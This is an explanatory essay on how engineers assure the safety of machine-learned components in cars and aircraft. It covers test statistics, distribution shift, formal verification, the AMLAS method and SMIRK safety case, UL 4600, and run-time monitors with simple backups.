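Airliners meet such targets because their makers do not rely on testing alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers examine the design and code until they have good reason to believe that few or no faults remain, and testing then supports that belief. Examining a neural network this way is much harder.

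### Fleets and simulation

One reply to these results is to test many copies at once. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 30 million hours in a month, enough to support a claim of one failure in 10 million hours. A claim of one failure in a billion hours would take about eight years, with the software unchanged throughout. Customers and other road users would bear the risk during the test. Manufacturers can avoid this by running new software in shadow mode, in which the car records the software's decisions without acting on them.

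Another approach, bootstrapping, is to claim less at first. A new system may have only a few copies in use, so together they may need to run for only 100,000 hours in the first year without a dangerous failure. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to support that claim if engineers already have strong evidence that the design is sound. The first year's experience then supports a larger claim for the second. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that the approach exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but argue that bootstrapping is ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable.

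Fleets also let manufacturers find and repair faults that testing missed. Bishop modelled this process in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he found that repairs considerably improve long-run safety, even if some are imperfect and the fleet keeps running after a fault appears. That is a good argument for reporting every incident, but it holds only if the first failures are few enough to tolerate.

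Simulation can be much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if software handles one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, meeting their requirement would take only 1.3 years of testing. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save almost no time. Computers have become far faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible, but they point out that the main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic. By 2020, the self-driving company Waymo had simulated 10 billion miles and driven 20 million on public roads, but simulated miles are useful only if the simulated rain, glare and pedestrians affect the software as real ones would.

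### Adding prior evidence

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian methods include this knowledge by starting with a degree of belief and updating it as results arrive. But assessors have to describe their initial beliefs in detail, and may add assumptions they cannot justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only what they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the system meets its design target. It then uses the set of beliefs that fits this statement and is least favourable to the claim.

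Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). If assessors are 90 percent confident, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, the worst case is a 10 percent chance that it is slightly worse than one.

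- odds before the test: 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9 to 1
- odds needed for 95 percent confidence: 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 to 1
- the test must multiply the odds by 19 ÷ 9 = 2.1

The logarithm of 2.1 is about 0.75, so the test needs about 0.75 ÷ p miles, or 69 million, instead of 3 ÷ p. If the assessors start with only 10 percent confidence, the test must multiply the odds by 171, and it needs 476 million miles. Strong prior evidence can therefore reduce the testing by three-quarters, but with weak prior evidence the requirement is stricter than the classical rule.

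All this depends on where the 90 percent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, though such backups have their own problems. Engineers could also look at how often similar systems, developed with similar care, turned out to be safe, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had collected little such evidence. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini observes that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong". An assessor who is overconfident at the start will approve the system too early, even if the calculation is conservative.

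Records that leave out how a system failed cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that can fail either by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, assessors may treat all failures alike and wrongly believe they are being cautious. In one case, the monitor failed once after a long clean record. When the analysis separated the two kinds of failure, restoring confidence took about 10 trillion further decisions without failure, roughly 1,000 times as many as when it ignored the difference. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of further decisions without failure was enough.

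### Why learned components are harder to test

Training examples are a learned component's only real specification, and they can never cover every possible input. They may also fit a rule that nobody intended. The National Academies describe a system that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. It would have scored very well on a test set that also showed bears in snow.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and what it meets in use. The National Academies give three causes:

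- **Gaps in the data.** The training pictures may not cover the whole operating domain, which is the range of conditions the system is meant to work in. A model trained on clean, well-lit stop signs will have trouble with signs in snow or glare.
- **Differences between simulation and reality.** Developers often simulate dangerous events because real examples are rare. For instance, a model may learn from simulated children running into the road and then miss a real child seen through a dirty lens.
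- **Changes in how common each case is.** Training reduces the average error, so a model may do badly on rare cases without much effect on its score. Medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital often make more errors at hospitals with a different mix of patients.

The third cause, a change in the mix of cases, can raise the error rate even when the model has seen every kind of case. Say a detector misses 1 percent of people on foot and 20 percent of people in wheelchairs. On a street where one person in 100 uses a wheelchair, it misses 1.2 percent of people overall. Outside a rehabilitation hospital where one in five does, it misses 4.8 percent, four times the rate, although the software and its miss rate for each group are the same.

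Even within its operating domain, a self-driving car will meet things that did not exist when developers trained its software, such as a new type of delivery robot. Ideally the software would detect that the object is unfamiliar and slow the car. But a neural network learns only the features it needs to tell its training examples apart. If none of those features distinguishes the robot from a litter bin, the network may confidently classify it as a bin and predict that it will stay still. Developers can test whether the software detects unfamiliar objects by showing it some they held back from training, but they can't know whether those resemble the new objects the car will meet.

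A system also has to detect when it has left its operating domain. The National Academies give the example of a driving system meant only for motorways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm the road, but the car may need a learned model to recognise fog, and that model makes errors too. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the camera may also be hard to recognise in the camera's images, so the car could miss both for the same reason, which would be a common-cause failure.

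The rule of three does not apply to deliberate manipulation, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and similar changes to objects. A model could classify a million ordinary stop signs correctly and still fail every time on one with the right sticker. The National Academies reported in 2025 that the best models had not got much beyond 70 percent accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such attacks.

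Finally, developers retrain learned components often, and a change that improves one skill may damage another. Tesla's 2021 recall followed a software update that made some cars brake for no reason. The surer assessors are that the new version is no worse, the more the old evidence counts. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the first version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If assessors are 99 percent sure that the new version is at least as safe, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. If they are only 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did, because their strong initial confidence applied only to the first version.

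### What a proof about a neural network covers

Engineers can also use a program called a verifier to try to formally prove that a neural network's output obeys a stated rule for every input in a stated range. The classic example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones. Its table of advice took up gigabytes of memory, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Each network has 300 neurons in its hidden layers, about 13,000 adjustable numbers, and five inputs that describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft.

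A neuron of this kind adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A verifier can work out the range of possible totals. For example, if a neuron computes x − y, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must be between 0.1 and 0.5. If the network then doubles that output and adds 1, the result must be between 1.2 and 2. This proves that the result never exceeds 3 for any of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

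With more layers, these ranges become too loose to prove anything useful, so the verifier splits the problem into cases according to which neurons output zero. Three hundred neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits, so the verifier must rule out most of them without checking each one. In 2017, researchers at Stanford used a verifier called Reluplex to prove that most of the networks they checked never give "no manoeuvre needed" the best score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within certain distances. The verifier also found inputs for which networks broke some other rules.

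Such a proof does not show that the sensors measured the distance correctly, or that the advice would prevent a collision if the other aircraft turned. ACAS Xu suits the method because its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can define "straight ahead" mathematically. Nobody can write a formula for all the pictures that contain a pedestrian. For image networks, researchers usually prove something narrower, for example that changing the brightness of any pixels by less than 1 percent would not alter the answer for one particular picture. The proof does not cover a picture of the same pedestrian taken a second later from a slightly different angle.

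*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, reports the 2025 results of the annual contest for these tools. Test problems in recent rounds have ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to image classifiers with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters), and in one case about 138 million, so size alone does not determine what can be verified. Verifiers can cover wide ranges of inputs for small networks with a few physical inputs, including some simple controllers, but for large image networks they can usually cover only tiny changes to individual pictures. For the large perception networks in cars, the National Academies conclude that engineers still have to rely on testing, and Winther and Fredriksen write that formal verification of networks with very many parameters "is not a practical reality".

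Even a correct proof may not hold for the product. The organisers of VNN-COMP found inputs that made a network break a rule on one computer but not on another, probably because different hardware rounds numbers differently. They published two sets of results, one of which allowed for small numerical differences. An engineer who verifies a network on a workstation therefore has to consider how the chip in the car or drone will run it.

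### Measuring each situation separately

Engineers who cannot prove that a detector works can still find out where it works badly. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain into situations, such as clear daylight or rain at night, and counts successes and failures separately for each. It uses these counts to estimate the detector's performance in each situation and how uncertain that estimate is. It then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs to produce an overall figure that also reflects how little evidence there is for rare situations.

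They tried it on YOLOv12, a modern object detector, with pictures from car cameras. The table shows how many of the pictured people the detector found.

| Situation | People in the pictures | Found | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

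The overall figure looks precise because it rests on nearly 25,000 cases, but it does not show how the detector performed in fog. The estimate for fog is slightly higher than 5 ÷ 22 because the method starts from a neutral assumption and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The starting assumption matters most when there is very little data. For example, the pictures included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimated the detection rate for that condition at 33 percent, with very high uncertainty, rather than zero.

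In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found five of 22 people. If its true detection rate were 65 percent and the cases were independent, it would find that few less than once in 10,000 tries. The cases are not fully independent, because people in the same picture share the same fog. An engineer would still have good reason to restrict the system now and collect more data later, whereas Herd and colleagues treat these conditions mainly as needing more testing.

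CUBICS depends on knowing which situation each picture belongs to. If a failure occurs when the car's estimate of the chance of rain is 80 percent, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Systematic labelling mistakes distort the results more. When the researchers deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, even a few wrong labels noticeably raised the estimate for fog, because there were so few real cases of it.

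Dividing the operating domain also multiplies the testing needed. Ten conditions with two values each, such as wet or dry and day or night, produce 1,024 situations. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 in each, testers would need 3,000 failure-free cases per situation, or about 3 million in total if they could choose the cases freely. On the road they can't, and some situations are rare. Only 22 of the 24,650 people in these pictures appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so testers would need pictures of about 3.4 million people to collect 3,000 from that situation alone.

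## What must a safety case for a learned component show?

A safety case for a learned component must explain how the component's errors could lead to harm, how rare those errors have to be, and why the evidence shows they are rare enough in the conditions of use. One of the few complete public examples covers SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system for a simulated car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) comes with the software, 185 gigabytes of images and the whole argument, so anyone can check the argument against the software and images. Checking them shows that one test limit is looser than the written requirement, and that in the final test the system misses a construction worker far more often than it misses the other adult.

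### Claims, reasoning and evidence

A safety case has three kinds of parts. Claims are statements that may be true or false, evidence consists of things like test results and inspection records, and reasoning explains why the evidence supports the claims. A small safety case for SMIRK could start from this main claim: on an empty country road, in clear daylight and at up to 70 km/h, the car brakes when it is about to hit a pedestrian, and at no other time. Four smaller claims would support it:

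- The learned model detects pedestrians reliably enough. The evidence is its results on pictures of people who did not appear in its training data.
- The system does not brake for other objects. The evidence is a set of tests with cones, cubes and similar shapes.
- The whole car reacts in time. The evidence is a set of simulated drives towards a pedestrian.
- The tests resemble the conditions named in the main claim. The evidence is a comparison of the test scenes with the operating domain.

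The reasoning is that a car will do what the main claim says if it detects pedestrians, ignores everything else and brakes in time. If the fourth claim is false, the evidence for the other three is worth little. The conditions in the main claim matter just as much, because the safety case does not cover a driver who relies on SMIRK at night.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS is mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged. It covers only the learned component and takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given.

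| Stage | What it must produce | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the component, allowing for backups and human users | An overlooked hazard, or a backup that doesn't work as assumed |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on the model's errors, including in changing conditions | A model that meets every limit and is still dangerous |
| 3. Data | Separate data for development, internal tests and final verification | A type of person or condition missing from the data |
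| 4. Training | A model, and a record of how developers chose it | Test pictures that leaked into the training data |
| 5. Verification | Results for every requirement, from people independent of the developers | A failed requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the complete system and a log of its expected errors | Conditions in use that differ from the tests |

Developers go back to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem.

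In the first stage, SMIRK's developers identified two hazards, either of which could be fatal. The car might fail to detect a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake unnecessarily, which the driver would have almost no chance of preventing.

SMIRK therefore checks several things before it brakes. First, a radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision. A learned detector then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second learned model, the anomaly detector, compares that part of the image with the training data and blocks the braking if that part differs too much.

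The second stage uses the hazards to set numerical requirements. For example, when a pedestrian is within 50 metres, SMIRK must not miss them in more than 7 percent of images. Hawkins and colleagues warn that errors counted the same way may not be equally dangerous. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is much less serious than reading it as 70 mph. A requirement can also leave people out. SMIRK's covers only upright pedestrians, so a model could meet it and still never detect someone who has fallen in the road.

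Borg and colleagues took most of their limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection rather than deriving them from a tolerable accident rate. Even if SMIRK meets the 7 percent limit, we can't infer from that how often a car using it would hit a pedestrian.

### From a system target to a miss rate

To derive a limit, engineers start with how often the system has to act. Suppose a driver fails to notice a pedestrian in the car's path once in every 10,000 hours of driving, and the braking system misses 1 percent of those pedestrians. The time between missed encounters is then

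10,000 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000,000 hours.

If dangerous encounters occur 100 times per million hours and one miss per million hours is tolerable, the component can miss at most 1 percent of them. On roads where such encounters are ten times as common, the same target allows a miss rate of only 0.1 percent.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a fuller example from aviation. A camera system warns pilots taxiing towards a No Entry sign. The pilots also watch for signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure and the target is fairly lenient. An earlier safety analysis allowed the learned component 4 failures per 10,000 flights. Pai converts this to 2 failures per 10,000 signs, because an average flight passes two signs.

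The model examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6. The system therefore fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more. If the chance of a miss is p in every image, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of failure is

P = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4 percent. Pai sets the limit at 10 percent, which gives a failure rate of about 5 in 100,000. A model that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore be good enough, if the misses really are independent.

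Pai also calculates how many test images engineers need. To have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured miss rate is wrong by more than 1.2 percentage points, they need

ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) = about 26,400 images.

These have to be independent as well, so 12 images from one approach to a sign do not count as 12.

### Why misses in successive frames cannot be multiplied

Pai states the independence assumption openly and offers a justification for it. For pedestrians, it can be badly wrong. Suppose a car's camera takes five frames of each pedestrian and the model misses the person in 10 percent of frames. If the misses were independent, the model would miss someone in all five frames only once in 100,000 encounters:

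0.1⁵ = 0.00001.

With one dangerous encounter every 10,000 hours, that would be one missed pedestrian per billion hours. But if one pedestrian in 100 wears dark clothing that the model misses in every frame, the car misses at least one pedestrian in 100, or one per million hours. That is 1,000 times as often, even though the average miss rate per frame could still be 10 percent.

SMIRK's results give an idea of how large the effect can be, even in a simulator with perfect weather. In the final test, the detector alone missed the pedestrian in 210 of 152,186 images taken within 80 metres, or 0.14 percent. Five frames contain ten pairs, so if the misses were independent, the share of five-frame sequences with at least two misses would be about

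10 × 0.0014² = 0.00002, or 0.002 percent.

The actual share was 0.13 percent, nearly 70 times higher.

AMLAS gives an example in which a pedestrian detector that is right only 80 percent of the time makes up for its errors through a majority vote over several frames. The example needs care because voting corrects brief errors, such as those caused by a flicker in the image, but not errors that persist across frames. If errors are independent across five frames, the vote misses about 6 percent of pedestrians. If the detector always misses the same people, the vote misses 20 percent, the same as a single frame.

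Engineers can avoid the problem by counting whole encounters instead of frames. For Pai's system, the 3 ÷ p rule gives 3 ÷ 0.0002 = 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a failure. This requires no assumption about how frames relate to each other, but the approaches must still be representative of those at real airports.

### SMIRK's data and training

AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness soon becomes difficult. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction:

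43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations.

Few developers could collect pictures of them all, so they have to say which are missing and why that is acceptable.

SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately very small, with no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. It still required 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians, which combined eight human figures with 616 combinations of speed, direction and distance. Another 100 scenes contained simple shapes.

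The developers split these scenes by figure. They trained the model on a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a businessman, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker for the final test. This is a harder test than new pictures of the same three people. But eight figures are very few, and the simulator had no girls or female road workers.

The lack of examples of things that are not pedestrians was a bigger problem. A simulated scene contains only what someone puts in it, and the only non-pedestrian object in the training data was a cylinder, whereas a real road has bins, signs and animals. The developers set the detection threshold so that false detections occurred in about 0.1 percent of development images, which was the limit. In the internal test, which included cones and spheres, the rate was 0.42 percent. The pedestrian detector could not meet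 the requirement alone, so SMIRK needed the anomaly detector to reduce the rate.

### SMIRK's verification results

Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the model ran the final test.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
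| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row doesn't support that. The written requirement is that 99 percent of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1 percent may fail. The paper instead compares the results with a limit of 3 percent. The complete system fails on 2.3 percent of sequences, which is within that limit but above the 1 percent that the requirement allows. One of the two limits may be a mistake, but the evidence doesn't establish the claim until someone settles which is right.

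The anomaly detector caused most of these misses. Within 80 metres, it reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972. Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection can lead to a long run of misses.

The construction worker accounted for 92 percent of the extra misses. Across all distances, misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the businesswoman rose from 74 to 87. He was the anomaly detector's main problem, although Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group, which is true of the detector at long range. Nobody in the training data wore work clothes, so the anomaly detector may have classified him as something other than a person. Reflective strips like those on work clothes also caused two real cars to fail in IIHS's tests, though possibly for a different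 reason.

When an image is unfamiliar, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the decision to the driver. This is safe if the object is a cone, but dangerous if it is a construction worker and the driver is looking at a phone. A safety case for this design would have to justify accepting more misses in exchange for less false braking. The developers' hazard analysis partly supports that trade-off by rating false braking as much harder for a driver to control, but it does not compare how often each would happen.

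### From the detector to the whole car

In the last stage, the developers ran 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked in all 25 of the original pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit her at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. Scores for the detector alone would not reveal this limit of the whole system.

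SMIRK never braked for a shape in the 26 runs that included one. Even if those runs were a random sample, they would support only the claim that its false-braking rate is below about one in nine. The simulator may also have made the task easier, because all pedestrians shared one radar signature and all shapes shared another.

AMLAS also requires a log of known weaknesses, so that engineers can design the rest of the vehicle to cope with them. SMIRK's log lists the anomaly detector as unreliable at close range, and the developers switched it off for anything within 10 metres. Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

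### Looking for reasons the argument fails

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend Assurance 2.0, a stricter kind of safety case that they developed. Its main addition is the defeater, a specific reason why part of the argument might be wrong (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*). The people writing the case deliberately look for defeaters, and they must then answer each one with evidence or openly accept the remaining risk.

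For SMIRK, one defeater would be "the system repeatedly misses some kinds of people". The construction worker's results confirm it, so the developers would have to retrain the anomaly detector or narrow the claim. Another would be "a pedestrian may be lying in the road". The developers could accept that one as outside SMIRK's task, but the carmaker would then need another way to protect that pedestrian.

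Assurance 2.0 also limits an argument to five kinds of step: making a vague claim specific, replacing a claim with an equivalent one, dividing a claim into parts, calculating something, and bringing in evidence. Side claims state what must be true for a step to be valid. If a step calculates misses per encounter from misses per frame, the side claim would be "misses in different frames are independent". SMIRK's data contradict this claim, and a reviewer is much more likely to ask for the data once the claim is written down.

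The aim is confidence that no credible new information would overturn. This standard is very hard to meet for a learned component, because its developers may find a new kind of failure every time they test it in new conditions. When they do, the failure counts as a new defeater (a reason to doubt the safety argument), and they have to reopen the case.

Nobody can be sure that a list of defeaters is complete, but a checklist can remind a team to ask questions such as who labelled the pictures or who cleans the cameras. Chen and colleagues propose one for self-driving cars that covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment in each of three phases, which are requirements, testing and use after launch.

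Experience from aviation suggests that a safety case should look hardest at whether the safety requirements cover all the hazards. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, failures in modern aircraft have come from requirements that did not, and no accident has happened because engineers failed to build a system to its specification. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the danger of one faulty sensor. Learned components are harder because engineers may choose the wrong requirements and also lack the detailed knowledge of how the model works that they would need to verify it with confidence.

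Most of SMIRK's evidence is about whether the detector meets its numerical targets. The choice of operating domain matters more but receives much less scrutiny. SMIRK works only in clear daylight, while most pedestrian deaths on US roads happen at night, so even a flawless safety case would leave most of the danger unaddressed. Bloomfield and Rushby list this kind of mistake, addressing the wrong risks, as one of three main ways AI assurance could go wrong. The other two are using techniques too weak for the risks and failing to communicate the claims to the public.

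### What UL 4600 asks for

Unlike AMLAS, which covers one component, UL 4600 covers a whole vehicle. The American safety organisation UL first published this standard in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case that also covers maintenance, software updates and the behaviour of other road users, but it doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a design. The standard has long lists of topics and common mistakes, and the manufacturer must address each mandatory item or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then reviews the safety case.

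UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would reveal if a claim in the safety case were false. If a manufacturer claims that its cars detect road workers as well as other people, it could count how often the cars come too close to each group. A rise in the count for road workers would show that the claim had failed, possibly before anyone was hurt. The lists come from experience, which makes them useful but weaker on hazards that nobody has met yet.

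### Driving systems that take instructions

Some recent driving systems are built on language models. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and written instructions, and produces driving commands and explanations in words. A passenger's instruction to turn left might be safe when the junction is empty but deadly if it sends the car in front of a lorry.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the safety case for a car driven by a vision-language-action (VLA) model should claim both that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. The second claim is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. The paper extends the usual hazard analysis to include what should happen after a safe instruction, and applies it to nine situations such as overtaking, reversing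 and waiting at a junction. Its example is SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator.

Dividing the case this way makes the trade-off between the two kinds of error explicit, but the nine situations describe only the traffic, not what passengers say. People can phrase the same dangerous request in many ways or give a false reason for it. A car that rejects a plain instruction to drive on the pavement might accept "the road is closed, so use the pavement". Test results would also be hard to generalise, because nobody knows how often passengers will make each kind of request or how they will phrase it.

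Chen and colleagues apply their checklist to end-to-end driving, in which AI turns sensor data into driving decisions without the usual separate components. Without a separate pedestrian detector, engineers have no miss rate to limit and must rely more on how the whole car behaves. Chen and colleagues add that a manufacturer can't just cite compliance with standards, because validated standards for such systems don't yet exist.

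The model may also change after approval. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI products depend on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice. After such an update, the safety case no longer describes the system in use.

### Criticisms of safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants approval, so they have reason to collect only favourable evidence. Defeaters are meant to counter this confirmation bias. But a team in a hurry can write weak defeaters and refute them, and Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has yet to solve. A separate team credited for every flaw it finds would have more reason to look for them.

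Independent review can also miss errors. Reviewers from several organisations inspected SMIRK's requirements, and independent engineers ran the final test, yet the two conflicting limits remained in the published paper. Outsiders can find the conflict only because Borg and colleagues published everything, which few manufacturers would do. Although SMIRK exists only in a simulator, its industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most traces of who had contributed what.

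Another criticism is that writing a safety case can replace the thinking it is supposed to record. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the fire risk that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that those responsible for the case had treated it largely as paperwork, because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

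Learned components may make this more likely, because they need so much paperwork. AMLAS calls for 34 items, even for a system as simple as SMIRK. Chen and colleagues also note that engineers sometimes diagram an argument after making the decisions it is supposed to justify. Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that engineers should start earlier and keep the document short. Those steps are sensible, but they don't guarantee careful thought. A more practical test is whether the safety case ever changed anything, for example by narrowing the operating domain or delaying a launch.

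Finally, nobody knows how to put a reliable number on confidence in a whole argument. Suppose a case depends on ten claims and reviewers are 95 percent sure of each. If their doubts are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

The 95 percent was only a judgement, and the true figure could be quite different if the doubts share a cause, such as an unrealistic simulator. It is best to use numbers for things that can be counted, such as missed pedestrians, and to list the remaining doubts in words for whoever approves the system. That person can then refuse approval over one serious doubt that a single overall percentage might have hidden.

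## Can a simpler backup remove the need to trust the AI?

A simple backup removes most of the need to trust an AI system if it can detect the danger without AI and still has time to act safely. A pressure switch on a chemical tank meets both conditions. A backup in a car often fails the first, because it may take a learned model to recognise a pedestrian who is about to step into the road. The second is harder to meet in an aeroplane, because it cannot stop in the air. Using another AI system as the backup helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because both may fail in the same situations.

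### Safe use instead of safe AI

Winther and Fredriksen argue that engineers should usually aim for safe use of AI rather than safe AI. Testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates, so engineers who want to show that the AI itself is safe have to constrain it by choosing a simpler kind of model, restricting what it learns, or rejecting outputs that break fixed rules. These constraints limit the performance that made AI attractive. If conventional equipment keeps the plant safe, engineers can use the most capable model available and even let it keep learning, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the model works.

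They describe two designs for a plant that already has an ordinary controller. Both add an AI controller and a run-time monitor, a separate component that watches a system in use and hands control to a safe fallback when limits are reached. In every control cycle, the monitor selects either the AI or the older controller to run the plant next. In one design, an independent safety function can also shut the plant down. The other has no such function, so the monitor and the older controller have to keep the plant safe by themselves.

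### A pressure rise in each design

Suppose a gas tank normally runs at 50 bar and may burst above 70. The AI closes the outlet valve too far, and the pressure climbs by half a bar a second.

If the plant has an independent safety function, the monitor might act at 55 bar by switching to the older controller, which reopens the outlet, and the plant loses a little efficiency. If the monitor fails, the pressure reaches 60 bar, and a separate sensor and safety computer shut the inlet valve. This stops production but keeps the tank safe. The monitor therefore serves mainly to prevent unnecessary shutdowns, and engineers have to show that neither the monitor nor the AI can interfere with the safety function.

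Without the safety function, nothing happens at 60 bar. Winther and Fredriksen say that engineers must then prove three claims:

- The monitor can detect that the system has left its set bounds, and hand over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The older controller can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the older controller fail.

The first claim depends on how fast the pressure can rise and how long the backup takes to stop it. If the monitor takes two seconds to react and the older controller takes another ten to stop the rise, the pressure climbs by 6 bar in those 12 seconds, so the monitor must act by 64 bar. If the pressure could climb by 2 bar a second, it would rise by 24 bar, and the monitor would have to act at 46 bar. That is below the normal pressure, so the AI would never be in control. Winther and Fredriksen consider how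 fast the system can change state to be the key question for this design.

The second claim needs new evidence because the older controller's good record comes from normal operation, but the controller now takes over only when the plant is already in trouble. The third claim would be false if, for example, both controllers shared a computer and the AI used all of the computer's processing time.

The burden of proof is also heavier. Suppose the AI makes this mistake once a year and the monitor misses one mistake in ten. A safety function that fails twice in 1,000 demands then gives

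1 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 accidents a year, or one in 5,000 years.

To match that without the safety function, the monitor and the older controller together could fail at most once in 5,000 mistakes, so they would have to meet SIL 3. The design with the safety function needs only SIL 2 for that function and a fairly mediocre monitor.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

The idea of guarding a complicated controller with a simple one dates back to at least 1998, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues' paper *ASTM F3269*. The standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for uncrewed aircraft.

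Aircraft makers normally have to show before a flight that each piece of software meets strict development standards. Run-time assurance lets an aircraft use software that can't meet those standards, such as a neural network, as long as other components that do meet them keep the aircraft in a safe state. ASTM's first example of run-time assurance is automatic ground-collision avoidance.

| Part | What it does | In ground-collision avoidance |
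|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally controls the aircraft | The pilot |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts use it | Checks the flight data |
| Safety monitor | Detects when the aircraft may leave its safe state | Predicts an impact with the ground |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | An autopilot steers away from the ground |
| Switch | Connects one source of commands at a time | Takes control from the pilot and returns it |

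The designer sets outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross and, inside them, a trigger threshold that leaves room to recover. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, the recovery function takes over. It may later return control to the complex function or keep flying the aircraft itself. If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds, the run-time assurance has failed.

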